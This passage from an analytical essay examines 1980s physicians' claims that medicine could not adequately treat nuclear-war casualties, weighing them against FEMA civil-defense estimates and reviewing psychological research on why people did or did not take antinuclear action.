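More hospital beds would be available if the rest of the country could help, as the Office of Technology Assessment assumed. In its example, Detroit is the only damaged place in the United States, and the federal government organizes outside aid. The country had 1,407,000 hospital beds in 1977. If 27 percent were empty, the roughly 380,000 free beds would exceed the 275,000 needed for 55 percent of Detroit's injured. But rescuers would have to get the wounded to them through streets full of debris, and the worst burns would need more than an ordinary bed. The country's 85 burn centers had perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 beds, and Detroit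 alone would have tens of thousands of burn victims.

Abrams reached a similar result for a bomb of the same size exploding above Detroit, which would injure 630,000 people. The country had enough doctors and nurses if they could reach the city, but it had only 1,333 burn beds for 42,000 patients. Michigan alone would have 41 burn beds left. The injured would need 1.28 million units of whole blood, and the country had 57,000. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that medical facilities would be inadequate even if an attack hit a single city and the whole nation helped, so the College was right about the main point.

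But the College left out that Detroit was the only city hit in the example. It also left out a line from the example's summary, in which the Office of Technology Assessment said that "an alert and informed population" could have greatly reduced the casualties. FEMA was saying much the same thing.

### Burns, blood and surviving doctors

The College used Hiroshima as its example of the loss of medical staff. The bomb killed 65 of the city's 150 doctors outright and wounded most of the others. It left 1,654 of 1,780 nurses (93 percent) dead or too badly hurt to work.

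Howard Hiatt had used some of the same history in June 1980 before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edward Kennedy (U.S. Senate, *Short- and Long-Term Health Effects on the Surviving Population*, 1980). Hiatt said that about 10,000 wounded people had made their way to Hiroshima's Red Cross hospital, which had 600 beds and six doctors and ten nurses able to help. Gene Fujita, a survivor, described joining an aid party that had no medicine and knew nothing about burns. He also told the senators that he and five schoolmates had slipped off to a makeshift bomb shelter to eat, which he thought had saved most of them.

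The College took its most vivid case from Hiatt. A 22-year-old man with third-degree burns over 85 percent of his body received 281 units of plasma and 147 units of red blood cells, had six operations, and died on the thirty-third day. Hiatt had told the Senate about what may have been the same patient, then still alive, describing him as a 20-year-old with burns over 90 percent of his body. Massachusetts General Hospital had 15 beds for acute burns, and the director of the burn unit told Hiatt that keeping one such patient alive strained the unit.

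Most burns would be smaller than those in this case, which shows how much care the worst burns need. Abrams estimated that about 60 percent of the severely burned survivors of a large attack would have burns over less than a fifth of the body. Simpler care could help many of them if it came soon enough. In one study Abrams cites, 63 percent of burn patients who reached a hospital two hours after injury died, compared with 88 percent of those who waited six to 23 hours. Radiation makes a survivable burn much more dangerous. In an experiment on dogs, a burn over 20 percent of the body killed 12 percent of the animals, a radiation dose of 100 rads killed none, and the two together killed 75 percent.

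Abrams based his estimates for an all-out war on one of FEMA's own scenarios, an attack of 6,559 megatons, the same total as in the Oak Ridge study of survivors' food supply. In that scenario, 93 million people survive, 32 million of them injured. The United States had 371,000 active physicians, and 87 percent worked in cities. Abrams counted all the city doctors as casualties, which left 48,000, or one for every 663 injured people. By the same method, 273,000 hospital beds would remain for 17.6 million patients, about 64 patients to a bed. Hospitals would need 64 million units of whole blood and would have about 14,000.

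Abrams called this a worst case, and it assumes that the doctors are still in the cities when the bombs arrive. Crisis relocation was supposed to move them out with everyone else. William Chipman, head of FEMA's population protection division, gave Kennedy's subcommittee the agency's estimates for both cases. If people stayed in the cities and sheltered in existing buildings, about 90 million would survive, and roughly a third of them would be injured or have radiation sickness. If relocation worked, about 180 million would survive, and more than six out of seven would be unhurt.

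FEMA's bad case would leave 30 million people needing treatment, a third of 90 million survivors. Its best case could leave almost 26 million, a seventh of 180 million, because many of the people whom relocation saved from death would still be hurt. But far more doctors would be alive to treat them. If four-fifths of the physicians survived, each would have up to 87 patients instead of 663. They would be working in small towns without the city hospitals, and no one would call the result adequate, but they could set bones, clean wounds and relieve pain. The College could be right about medicine even if FEMA was right about relocation.

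### What prevention meant

Hiatt told the Senate that when treatment does not work or costs too much, medicine turns to prevention, as it had with lung cancer and heart disease. Nobody at the hearing disputed this. Chipman used the same language in his written statement, saying that FEMA was not responsible for treating the wounded but could make a large indirect contribution "in the area of prevention, not care", because people who had left the cities would not be burned there.

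Chipman had a point. Public health officials count seat belts as prevention, even though they prevent injuries and not collisions. An evacuation that works is prevention of the same kind. To get from "we cannot treat these injuries" to "we must stop the war", the physicians also had to claim that evacuation and shelter would not keep people from being hurt. PSR made that claim in its 1980 telegram to the American and Soviet leaders. The hospital figures don't support it, because they describe what happens after people are injured.

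Agreeing that nuclear war had to be prevented also did not settle how to prevent it. When Helen Caldicott spoke in San Francisco in April 1981, Synapse, a student newspaper at the University of California's medical campus there, asked the Pentagon for its view and printed both. *This Date in UCSF History* (1981) reports Caldicott's argument that more defense spending could only help start a war. Lieutenant Colonel Mark Foutch replied that the United States was trying to avoid a war by making the consequences of an attack too severe. A doctor could therefore accept every medical figure in the argument and still favor new missiles as a way to prevent war.

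Hiatt seems to have recognized this. He said that preventing an epidemic takes an effective prescription, and he left it to the senators to find one that would prevent nuclear war and protect the country's security. The College went a little further and urged the government to continue and emphasize talks on mutual nuclear disarmament. Christine Cassel and Andrew Jameton argued in *Medical Responsibility and Thermonuclear War* (1982) that working to prevent such a war was part of a physician's professional responsibility.

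### From "no adequate response" to "no response"

The physicians sometimes said that treatment would fall far short of what the injured needed, and at other times that there would be no treatment at all.

The oldest version of this argument is in the 1962 articles on Boston. According to the medical school's magazine, Harvard Medicine (2018), Lown worked on them with Victor Sidel, Jack Geiger and David Nathan. They and their colleagues considered a 20-megaton attack. Nathan later co-wrote an article in The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer doctors, that gives their estimate as about 2.25 million deaths and says the series discussed "the impossibility of a medical response".

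Geiger gave the Senate a fuller account of the reasoning in 1980. He estimated that perhaps 1,600 of Boston's 6,000 physicians would still be able to work, with about 1,700 injured people each. A doctor who spent 15 minutes on each patient and worked 16 hours a day would need up to 26 days to see them all once, and most would have died by then. The 26 days is correct for 1,700 patients, but the other figures don't fit together. They imply 2.7 million injured, and adding 2.25 million dead gives roughly the population of all Massachusetts. Hiatt's figures for a one-megaton bomb on Washington are more consistent. He estimated that 2,500 doctors would face 800,000 injured people and would need five days to see each of them for 15 minutes.

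Geiger's conclusion was more careful than Nathan's phrase. He said that under most of the circumstances they had considered, any medical response would fail to prevent millions of deaths. This allows for a response that saves some people. PSR omitted that qualification in its February 1980 telegram, reported by Webbe, which called medical disaster planning for nuclear war "meaningless" and recovery impossible.

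At Airlie in March 1981, IPPNW used both the "no adequate response" and "no response" versions of the message on a single page, depending on the size of the attack. If one bomb hit one city, the country "might cope partially", and surviving doctors could work with outside help, though far below acceptable medical standards. If bombs hit tens or hundreds of cities, medical care would fall back to the level of earlier centuries, and "no response to medical needs could be expected from medicine." This is the clearest example of the shift from one version to the other. The delegates did not apply "no response" strictly, since medicine at the level of earlier centuries is still a response. Surgeons then set fractures and amputated limbs. In their appeal to heads of government, the delegates returned to the milder wording, that "effective" care would be impossible.

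The American Medical Association was more cautious. PSR members had approached its board by the spring of 1981. In the December 1981 statement, as the College quotes it, the association promised to help educate the federal government and to prepare materials on the medical consequences of nuclear war for doctors and the public. A supporter of civil defense could have agreed to this commitment to educate.

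The College adopted its own paper in April 1982 and kept the word "adequate". It wrote that there was "no possible adequate medical response" when hundreds of thousands were injured, most hospitals were destroyed and most medical staff were dead. But it also called planning futile, which is a stronger claim, because a plan can be worth having even if it leaves most needs unmet.

The message also spread outside medicine in a form close to PSR's. In the summer of 1982 the Central Conference of American Rabbis, the organization of Reform rabbis, adopted a resolution for a nuclear freeze. Its *Nuclear Arms Freeze* (1982) warns of death, injury and disease on an unprecedented scale, almost the words PSR had used at Harvard in 1980, and dismisses civil defense and medical treatment together as "totally inadequate". A congregation hearing this would probably not have separated the claim about hospitals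 from the claim about shelters, although the evidence for the claim about hospitals was much better.

### One bomb on the listener's city

The physicians usually began by describing a single bomb on a place the audience knew, such as Boston in 1962. At the Senate hearing, Hiatt put the bomb above the White House and worked outward. Almost everyone within a mile and a half would die, and he pointed out that this area included the hearing room. About nine miles away, in Bethesda and Alexandria, brick and wooden buildings would suffer moderate damage. Hiatt then asked whether the injured could go to George Washington University Hospital, and answered that both it and Georgetown's hospital would be gone.

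Caldicott, PSR's president, gave the best-known speech of this kind. About 180 people heard her in San Francisco. Synapse reported that she spoke of "extinction" and described one bomb on one small American city, with 100,000 cases of burns, trauma and radiation sickness, and bodies hurled hundreds of feet. She said people in shelters would suffocate. Anyone who survived underground would have to stay there for two weeks and would come out to find hundreds of thousands dead and civilization gone, with no more Bach or Brahms.

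One bomb on a small city would not do this. Partway through the speech, the attack grows from one explosion to a world war, and a listener could easily miss the change. The physical details are also doubtful. Synapse reports Caldicott as equating one megaton with 20 million tons of TNT, when it is one million, and as saying that everything within 30 miles would be obliterated. In Hiatt's example, a one-megaton bomb destroys everything within a mile and a half. Blast distances grow roughly with the cube root of a bomb's power, so a 20-megaton bomb would cause total destruction about 2.7 times as far out, or to four miles, and moderate damage to about 24 miles. The reporter may have garbled the numbers, but they would have had the same effect on readers.

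Caldicott told the audience that nuclear war was "a medical issue, not a political issue." She also attacked the defense budget and called the space shuttle part of a military plan. She hoped that the Women's Party for Survival, a group she had founded, would lobby Congress while PSR, then about 4,000 physicians, did the educating. She said doctors whose patients asked about the Russians should look at them and answer, "I'm worried about your children." Critics complained that speeches like hers numbed people, and Caldicott herself blamed psychic numbing for the arms race. But she also gave her listeners things to do, almost all of them political.

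PSR also used a film, *The Last Epidemic*, whose title nearly matched that of Hiatt's 1980 article, "Preventing the Last Epidemic". Robert Gould, a pathologist who has led PSR's San Francisco Bay chapter since 1989, writes in his May 2026 essay *Countering the Fallacy of a "Bomb Shelter"* that PSR showed the film at medical symposia in more than 30 cities, and that these meetings built networks of activists and public support for disarmament. Gould is loyal to PSR, and the film's audiences had chosen to come. Meetings also give people contacts and a date for the next meeting, so if the symposia moved people to act, the frightening description of the bomb may have been only part of the reason.

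### Patients whom doctors could have helped

The easiest way to challenge the physicians' argument was to assume a different kind of attack. At the Senate hearing, Senator Claiborne Pell asked what difference it would make if Washington had shelters like those in Switzerland, which required them in new buildings. Edward Conrad of the Defense Nuclear Agency answered that the Soviet Union was more likely to strike missile, submarine and bomber bases than to bomb cities directly. Cities might then get intense fallout without blast or fire, he said, and a basement with a protection factor of 100 could save someone who would otherwise receive a lethal dose of radiation.

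Geiger replied that shelters encouraged a false sense of safety. In the early 1960s, he said, officials had urged Americans to build fallout shelters while saying almost nothing about blast and heat, which would kill far more people in a direct attack on cities. Even an exchange aimed at missiles, with 5,000 megatons on each side, could spread lethal fallout over five million square miles. Survivors might come out of their shelters to find no food and no working economy. When Pell pressed for a figure, Geiger said shelters would make a "miniscule" difference in a direct attack on a city.

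This answers Pell's question but only partly answers Conrad, because people must survive the attack before they can face a ruined economy. Later in the hearing, Geiger conceded most of the point. He said that there would be survivors and that various measures could increase their number, although each would suit some attacks and not others. Whether medicine could respond, he said, depended "almost entirely on the scenario one invents". If doctors and equipment remained outside the damaged areas and could enter safely once the radiation had dropped, they would save some people and ease the pain of others.

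Abrams gave a medical reason to take such cases seriously. Hospital care with antibiotics, transfusions and fluids, or a bone marrow transplant, often determines whether people exposed to 300 to 1,000 rads survive. In the earlier fallout example, a shelter with a protection factor of 10 let through about 340 roentgens (nearly the same as 340 rads for this purpose) over two weeks, which is at the lower end of this range. A town downwind of a missile base might have many such patients and an undamaged hospital. Its doctors would have useful work to do, although they would have trouble choosing whom to treat because, as Geiger pointed out, lethal and survivable doses cause the same early symptoms.

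The physicians' best reply was that even a limited attack would be a huge disaster. The Office of Technology Assessment examined an attack on oil refineries with only ten missiles and found that the country could recover economically, though it called the impact of even a small attack "enormous". The limited-attack objection therefore refutes the claims that there would be no medical response and no effective civil defense, but not the claim that medicine could not adequately treat the casualties of a bombed city.

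### The duty to treat survivors anyway

Other critics were doctors who accepted that care would be inadequate but thought they had to plan for it anyway. The California Medical Association had held that prevention was the only defense against nuclear war, but in 1983 it resolved to work with the state on plans for the medical consequences. Fort Freedom, a website that favors civil defense, reproduces the text as *California Medical Association on Nuclear War Preparedness* (1983). The association blamed the earlier preoccupation with prevention for a "total lack of preparation". It argued that one nuclear explosion would not automatically set off all the others, and that even an all-out war would probably leave many pockets of relatively unscathed people. It called organized medicine's failure to plan for these people appalling.

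The resolution's argument that almost 2,000 earlier nuclear explosions had not seriously hurt life on earth is weak, because nearly all of these were tests away from cities. According to Fort Freedom, the resolution was probably influenced by Doctors for Disaster Preparedness, a group founded to oppose PSR's view. Jane Orient, an internist, kept the group going in Arizona, where the state medical association passed a similar resolution in 1987.

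Still, the objection identifies a gap in the physicians' argument. Hiatt used lung cancer as an example of a disease that called for prevention, but doctors who campaigned against cigarettes kept treating it. Poor treatment results are a good reason to put more effort into prevention, but they rarely justify giving up treatment. The College itself wanted doctors to learn to sort and treat blast, burn and radiation injuries to prepare for reactor accidents, and the same training would be useful after a bomb.

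PSR's sympathizers could answer that they had never proposed to abandon the wounded. They objected to planning because it suggested to the public that medicine could cope. *The Family Physician and Nuclear War*, a 1982 article in the *Journal of Family Practice*, criticizes any plan it describes as meant to soften a nuclear attack on the American population. Whether such plans make people complacent, or make leaders readier to risk war, is a question about psychology and politics. Doctors who believe the plans have either effect have a reason to refuse to take part in planning. Otherwise, they have no good excuse for being unprepared to treat survivors.

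### Whether the argument was political

The third complaint was that the physicians used medicine as a cover for politics. In 1982 the Association of the United States Army's *Doctors Obstructing Plans for Combat Medical Care* blamed "politically active physicians" for resisting a military plan to use civilian hospitals. Physicians for Civil Defense, of which Orient was president, made a much later attack in *Activist Doctors Still Disseminating Flawed, Dangerous Advice on Nuclear Weapons* (2015). The group accused PSR of assuming no protective measures in predicting millions of casualties, and of persuading Americans that resistance is futile.

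The College openly asked for disarmament talks and quoted the nineteenth-century pathologist Rudolf Virchow, who wanted medicine to enter political life. Hiatt said there was no reason to consider nuclear war in strictly medical terms. Caldicott's "medical, not political" claim is much harder to defend, given the rest of her speech.

The political aim doesn't make the bed counts wrong, since those came from an office of Congress, and Abrams took his picture of all-out war from a FEMA scenario. The aim is more evident in what the physicians left out. The College omitted what an informed population could do, and Abrams's worst case assumed that every doctor stayed in the city. To that extent, Orient's complaint about the casualty figures is fair. But she could be right about them and still have no answer to the shortage of care, because no protective measure would have given Detroit 42,000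 burn beds.

### The claim in 2025 and 2026

*Accidental Nuclear War* (1998), by Forrow, Blair and colleagues, recalled that in the 1980s many medical organizations came to see preventing nuclear war as one of the profession's most important goals. The claim that medicine could not adequately treat the casualties has also lasted, and in places it has broadened. IPPNW held its world congress in Nagasaki in October 2025, with 324 participants. *From Nagasaki, a Prescription for Survival* (2025), a report from the congress published by Common Dreams, gives the message to communities as "no adequate medical or humanitarian response to the use of nuclear weapons." That includes the use of a single bomb, which the 1981 delegates had thought a country might partly cope with, though they too said care would fall below acceptable standards.

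Gould's 2026 essay makes a narrower claim about medicine. He says there is no adequate medical response to a thermonuclear war between major nuclear powers. He is as firm about shelters as PSR was in 1980, and he extends the point to the environment. He writes that there is no place to hide from the destruction of the planet's health, just as fallout shelters offered no place to hide in the Cold War.

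Physicians now emphasize famine more than hospital beds. In a joint editorial, *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*, medical journal editors and IPPNW physicians (Abbasie, Ali and colleagues, 2023) estimate that a war with 250 weapons could kill 120 million people outright and put two billion at risk of starvation as smoke disrupts the climate. They ask nuclear-armed states to adopt a no-first-use policy, take weapons off hair-trigger alert and pledge not to use them in current conflicts. Lin (2025) reports in *Health Professionals Speak Out against the New Nuclear Arms Race* that more than 120 medical journals published a newer editorial on the same theme. If the famine estimates are right, they strengthen the case against relying on shelters for a large war, because people who spent two weeks underground would still face failed harvests.

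Lee, Kellis and colleagues (2025), including the PSR board member Joseph Hodgkin, make a new argument for the duty to act in *Why and How Should Physicians Mitigate Threats of Nuclear War?* They say physicians should act because the risk of nuclear war is now very high and physicians have helped reduce it before. They credit IPPNW with a part in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They want doctors to lobby Congress, oppose new weapons programs and join campaigns such as Back from the Brink, which PSR supports and which seeks a negotiated end to nuclear weapons. They reject the view that such work is admirable but optional, and suggest that shaming colleagues who neglect the danger could be worthwhile. Their argument depends heavily on whether campaigning works, and hardly at all on the number of hospital beds, because doctors would have much less reason to campaign now if their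 past campaigns had never changed anything.

The government still tells people to take shelter after a nuclear explosion. In recent years FEMA's advice has been to get into the nearest solid building, go to the basement or the middle, and stay there for about a day unless officials say otherwise. This is far more modest than crisis relocation because it involves no evacuation or digging. It is meant for people outside the zone of destruction, who can avoid the worst of the fallout by staying indoors for a day and may then never need one of the scarce hospital beds.

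At least one medical association accepts both ideas. In *Nuclear War/Weapons*, a policy that dates from 1983 and was reaffirmed in 2023, the Washington State Medical Association holds that there can be no adequate medical preparedness for nuclear war and that prevention is the only reasonable response, in nearly the same words the College used in 1982. The association also refuses to support activities "which imply that nuclear war is survivable." Yet the same policy endorses planning for the consequences of "nuclear incidents". The association does not define an incident, so its members have to decide for themselves whether one bomb on Seattle would count as an incident or as nuclear war.

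## Believing nuclear war preventable or believing it survivable

FEMA wanted Americans to believe they could survive a nuclear war, and PSR wanted them to believe they could help prevent one. In *The Threat of Nuclear War*, a 1983 article in the *Journal of Social Issues*, the social psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared people who had acted on each belief. The groups were antinuclear activists, survivalists (people who build shelters, store food and water, and plan their families' evacuation), and, for comparison, the general public. Tyler and McGraw asked how likely nuclear war was, how much people worried about it, and whether it could be prevented or survived. They also asked how much control people felt they had and who was responsible for the danger.

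In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, a review of more than 50 studies, the psychologist Fiske (1986) reported that activists thought nuclear war was preventable but not survivable, while survivalists thought the reverse.

Tyler and McGraw's Chicago respondents put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in two. The activists thought war more likely than the general public did, and the survivalists also rated it as relatively probable. The activists worried about it more than the public did, but the survivalists did not report being worried.

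Theories of fear appeals can explain the survivalists, who saw a serious threat, believed they had an answer to it and stayed calm. The activists also believed they had an answer, but they worried. A likely reason is that a family can feel safe once it has a shelter it trusts, while a petition leaves the missiles in place. The dissertation *The possibility of nuclear war*, a questionnaire study of 67 women and 49 men, similarly found that people who believed citizens' efforts could reduce the chance of war tended to report more distress about it.

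The activists scored higher than the public on political efficacy. They also had a stronger internal locus of control, the general belief that what happens in one's life depends on one's own actions. Survivalists scored low on both, which surprised Fiske and is odd for people who have built shelters. But the low scores fit their view that historical forces, not governments or ordinary citizens, were responsible for the danger. Someone who thinks history is heading for war may see preparing a shelter as the only thing left to do.

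The activists blamed governments for the threat but thought citizens had a moral obligation to work against it. Tyler and McGraw quoted Jesse Jackson to illustrate this attitude, and *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) repeats the line: "You are not responsible for being down, but you are responsible for getting up."

### Where each message belongs

The physicians' message, especially as Caldicott delivered it, matches the activists' beliefs. The survivalists' view also had advocates. Reason's *Don't Plan to Die* (1982) used Caldicott's book *Nuclear Madness* as its main example of misleading stories about nuclear war. It warned that people who believed such stories might die in a war or its aftermath when they could have been saved. If that is right, the physicians' message could itself lead to deaths.

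FEMA is harder to place. Its officials thought deterrence could prevent nuclear war, but they saw deterrence as the government's job and preparation as the household's. The table below classifies sources by their position on whether citizens can help prevent a war, so it groups FEMA's booklet with the survivalists, although the agency's officials were not fatalists.

| | "I could survive a nuclear war" | "I could not survive a nuclear war" |
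|---|---|---|
| **"Citizens can help prevent it"** | A reader who accepted both FEMA's shelter advice and the College of Physicians' call for prevention | Antinuclear activists; the physicians' message |
| **"Citizens cannot prevent it"** | Survivalists; *Don't Plan to Die*; FEMA's advice to households, which gave them no part in prevention | Most of the public, who were inactive |

The rows also mention citizens because people can believe in prevention and want more weapons, as the Pentagon's reply to Caldicott showed. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reprints a survey item from the 1980s that expresses this view, that a strong nuclear arsenal can prevent nuclear war. The columns concern a person's own survival, not the country's. A woman in Manhattan could accept FEMA's claim that most Americans would survive and still expect to die herself.

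If a physician convinces a survivalist that fallout will get into the shelter, the survivalist stops believing that nuclear war is survivable but still doesn't believe that citizens can prevent it, and so joins the inactive majority. To become an activist, the survivalist would also have to believe that citizens can prevent a war. PSR's speakers usually made both claims in one evening, so we can't tell from the growth of their movement alone which claim brought people in.

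### The people who did nothing

Fiske summarized the public's behavior as "Most people do nothing." They told pollsters that they favored a freeze, but they did not write to their representatives, join or give money to the movement's organizations, or sign petitions. Yet by 1983 about 70 percent rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, so expecting to die was not enough to make most people politically active.

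Fiske compared the average citizen to a friend who had cancer and about a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend believed she could do nothing to change the odds, so she seldom thought about the disease and went on with her life. Some people called her brave, and others said she was denying reality. Fiske chose one in three because people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at about a third, and most people expected to die if it came. Using the Chicago estimate would make the odds nearly one in two.

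These figures are probably less exact than they look, because some people may say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. In 2020, Americans on average still put the odds of a nuclear weapon going off on US soil at about 50/50, according to *Americans perceive likelihood of nuclear weapons risk as 50/50 tossup* (2020).

In the studies Fiske reviewed, activists held only somewhat stronger opinions than everyone else. They differed more in how often they thought about nuclear war, which psychologists call the salience of an issue. Activists thought about it for several minutes a day and pictured concrete scenes, such as people screaming and buildings on fire, while other people tended to speak of "utter destruction". Activists also had a much stronger sense of political efficacy. They were more likely to have taken part in other kinds of politics, and they felt that their family and friends supported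 their activism. Age, sex and social class did not reliably predict who became active.

Darland (1985), in *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism*, tested many of the same beliefs in East Lansing, Michigan, on 34 activists, nine of them from the local PSR chapter, and 59 nonactivists. The activists rated the likelihood of nuclear war at about 4.0 on average, and the nonactivists at 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant even odds. The activists also scored higher on efficacy and on how severe they thought a war would be. People scored higher on one item of the severity scale if they disagreed that the country could survive through adequate civil defense and planning.

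Darland's results complicate Fiske's emphasis on efficacy. Reported activism correlated at 0.50 with efficacy, 0.57 with severity and 0.66 with likelihood. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) The severity scale also measured moral feeling, with items such as being angry at talk of a "winnable" nuclear war, so it does not isolate whether people thought they would survive. Activism correlated most strongly, at 0.74, with disagreement with the government's policies on nuclear arms and related matters.

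Later Canadian research compared the arms race with the environment, an issue on which people were readier to act. Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr (1992), in *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior*, surveyed 140 adults about the arms race and another 140 about the environment. On both issues, activists differed from other people in how threatened they felt, how well they thought the available tactics worked, and how much moral responsibility they felt. Nemiroff, in *Determinants and distinguishing variables of pro-disarmament behaviour*, reports that all three were higher for the environment than for the arms race, as was the sense that people acting together had some control. These differences may be one reason that people who worried about both problems did more about the environment.

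Psychologists disagreed about whether most people's inactivity was a psychological problem. In *Scared stiff*, written as advice to peace activists, Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti argued that most people were psychically numbed and that describing the bomb to them again would only numb them further. Fiske thought that researchers who cared strongly about nuclear war too easily assumed that everyone else did too, deep down. Most people do little about any political issue beyond voting, and if they are right that their own efforts would change nothing, it is not irrational to stay calm and do nothing.

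The surveys cannot quite settle this, because a numb person and an unconcerned one would both report little worry. Fiske's explanation is simpler, though, because it does not require a hidden terror that the surveys failed to find. In practice, the two sides gave similar advice, which was to offer people an action they could believe would work. PSR's executive director, Jane Wales, had reached the same conclusion by 1984. According to Sandman and Valenti, she realized that the time for speeches like Caldicott's had passed when someone interrupted one to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

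### What a shelter and a petition are worth

A rough calculation helps to show why losing faith in shelters might do little for political action. It is only an illustration, and most of the numbers are invented. Take a woman who, for the moment, cares only about her own survival. Her chance of dying in a nuclear war is the chance of war multiplied by her chance of dying if it comes. A shelter lowers the chance of dying, and political action lowers the chance of war:

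value of a shelter = chance of war × survival it adds

value of political action = reduction in the chance of war × chance of dying if war comes

Suppose she puts the chance of war at one in three, as people in Pittsburgh did, and believes that a shelter would raise her chance of surviving from 5 to 50 percent. The shelter is then worth

1/3 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.15,

or 15 percentage points of survival. Suppose she also thinks that her own letters and marches would reduce the chance of war by one in a million. With a shelter to go to, she has a 50 percent chance of dying if war comes, so her political work is worth 0.5 in a million.

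Then she hears a PSR speaker and decides that the shelter is useless. Its value falls from 15 percentage points to zero. Her chance of dying if war comes rises to 95 percent, and the value of her political work rises to 0.95 in a million, 1.9 times what it was (0.95 ÷ 0.50). That is the largest increase this change could produce, because some of her reasons for wanting to prevent a war, such as saving her city, may not depend on whether she survives, and those were just as strong before the speech.

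A neighbor might think the same letters and marches would reduce the chance of war by one in a thousand, which would make political action worth a thousand times as much to the neighbor as to her. The size of that gap is an assumption, because the usual efficacy questions record whether people agree that they have a say in government, not a numerical estimate. But beliefs could plausibly differ that much, since one person may think of a single vote and another of a movement that stops the arms race.

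The factor of 1.9 depends on her initial estimate of her chance of surviving. If she had accepted FEMA's figure of 80 percent, the drop to 5 percent would multiply the value of political action by 4.75. If she had been nearly as confident as Thomas Jones, say 95 percent, the drop would multiply it by 19. The physicians' attack on shelters could therefore have mattered a good deal to people who really trusted civil defense. By 1983 there can't have been many of them, given how many people already rated their chances as poor.

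Talking people out of building shelters would also matter if shelter building and politics competed for their free time. A woman who gives up digging a shelter might spend her Saturday collecting signatures instead, but only if she thinks politics is worth the time.

Self-interest is the least realistic part of the example. At one in a million, her political work is hardly worth a stamp if she counts only herself. If she counts all of the roughly 230 million Americans of the time, and expects 95 percent of them to die in a war, the same work saves about 220 lives on average:

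0.000001 × 0.95 × 230,000,000 ≈ 220.

This may partly explain why activists stood out for their sense of moral obligation. Losing faith in everyone's shelters still multiplies the total by only 1.9, from about 115 lives.

Fuld and Nevin (1988) also used decision theory in *WHY DOESNT EVERYONE WORK TO PREVENT NUCLEAR-WAR*. They concluded that most people did not act because they felt that one person could not make a difference, and that teaching them about the nuclear threat was unlikely to work without also trying to make them feel that their own actions could matter.

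Few people make calculations like these before going to a meeting. A frightening speech can also make listeners think about nuclear war more often, or persuade them that citizens have more influence than they thought, and the example leaves out both effects. Experiments are a better way to find out how a speech or a film such as *The Day After* affects an audience.

### Beliefs that may come after the action

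Tyler and McGraw studied people who were already activists or survivalists, so their results cannot show whether the belief or the activity came first. Sandman and Valenti thought that action often came first. They wrote that people who circulate petitions find that others are more likely to read the literature after signing than before. They explained this by cognitive dissonance, the theory that people look for information and attitudes that justify what they have already done. On this theory, a survivalist who has spent the family's savings on a shelter has a strong motive to believe that it will work.

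Activists also learned from one another. PSR's members in East Lansing showed films and gave talks on the medical effects of nuclear war. Someone who joined for another reason, such as a friend's membership, would soon have heard that nuclear war was not survivable. Members' sense of political efficacy could also grow after they joined, since helping to fill a hall gave them some evidence that organizing works.

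The groups were also self-selected and differed in other ways. In some studies, including Tyler and McGraw's, activists were more likely to be liberal, Democratic, educated, and well-off. Distrust of President Reagan might have led a Democrat both to reject the administration's shelters and to join the freeze campaign, without either decision leading to the other. Darland's strongest correlation, with disagreement with government policy, fits this explanation well. Her comparison group was also unusual, because 39 of the 59 nonactivists were students in a course on social movements. On average, the nonactivists were almost nine years younger than the activists.

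Even so, the survivalists show that people can trust their own preparations and have little faith in politics. To learn whether taking away that trust would have given them more faith in politics, someone would have had to follow the same people as their beliefs changed. Kause and colleagues found 256 articles, published between 1987 and January 2024, on people's responses to nuclear weapons. Only nine studied activists, and Kause and colleagues still call for longitudinal studies, which question the same people repeatedly.

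## What experiments found about fear, efficacy and action

Unlike a survey of activists, an experiment lets the researcher decide who hears which message and then see what they do. Few psychologists ran experiments on nuclear war, and those who did worked mostly with students. Far more studied *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. So many people watched it on the same night that researchers could treat it as an experiment on the whole country.

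### Which kind of efficacy predicts action

Wolf, Gregory and Stephan (1986) applied protection motivation theory to politics and measured what people intended to do against nuclear war. In their study, response efficacy meant believing that political action works, and self-efficacy meant feeling capable of taking it. Fiske, who reviewed the study before publication, reports that people intended to do more if they thought nuclear war both likely and severe. They also intended to do more if they felt capable of political action and believed it works. Fiske considered the link between political efficacy and intention substantial by the standards of social science. The theory can therefore apply to political action, such as signing a petition, as well as to self-protection, such as using a water filter, as long as researchers measure efficacy for the action they recommend. However, the study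 measured intentions, which people often don't act on.

Fox and Schofield (1989) ran an experiment with 111 students, varying how salient nuclear war was and how much personal risk the students saw in it. They also measured the students' sense of efficacy and offered them a real petition to sign. Schatz (1991), in *Perceptions of efficacy and socio-political activism*, a master's thesis that reviews this research, reports that general political efficacy did not correlate with activism in the study. Nuclear efficacy, the belief that one's own actions can reduce the threat of nuclear war, correlated with some measures of antinuclear behavior but not others. Schatz also credits "Lee and Schofield (1989)", possibly the same experiment under a wrong name, with finding that nuclear efficacy predicted who signed a petition for disarmament by both sides, while general political efficacy did not.

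An experiment with 111 students can miss sizable effects. If half of them received each version of a message and about half of all students signed, the signing rates for the two versions would have to differ by about 27 percentage points for the researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Fox and Schofield also measured efficacy without trying to change it, so their result, like those of the activist surveys, cannot show whether the belief or the activity came first.

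Schatz explains the mixed results by arguing that a belief predicts behavior best when the two are equally specific. An earlier review covered 30 studies that looked for a link between activism and internal locus of control, a very general belief. Nineteen found no link, five found the expected link, four found the opposite, and two were contradictory. Tyler and McGraw's survey also fits the explanation, because antinuclear behavior was more closely associated with believing that war could be prevented than with general political efficacy.

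Schatz also distinguished between believing that letters can influence the government and believing that one's own letters can. In the thesis, Schatz tested both distinctions at the University of Massachusetts on the issues of nuclear war, the environment and a financial crisis. Specific and personal beliefs were generally more strongly associated with activism. This suggests a weakness in the physicians' appeals, which were often as general as Lown's phrase "aroused and informed citizenry", because a reader could agree with such an appeal and still see no point in writing a letter.

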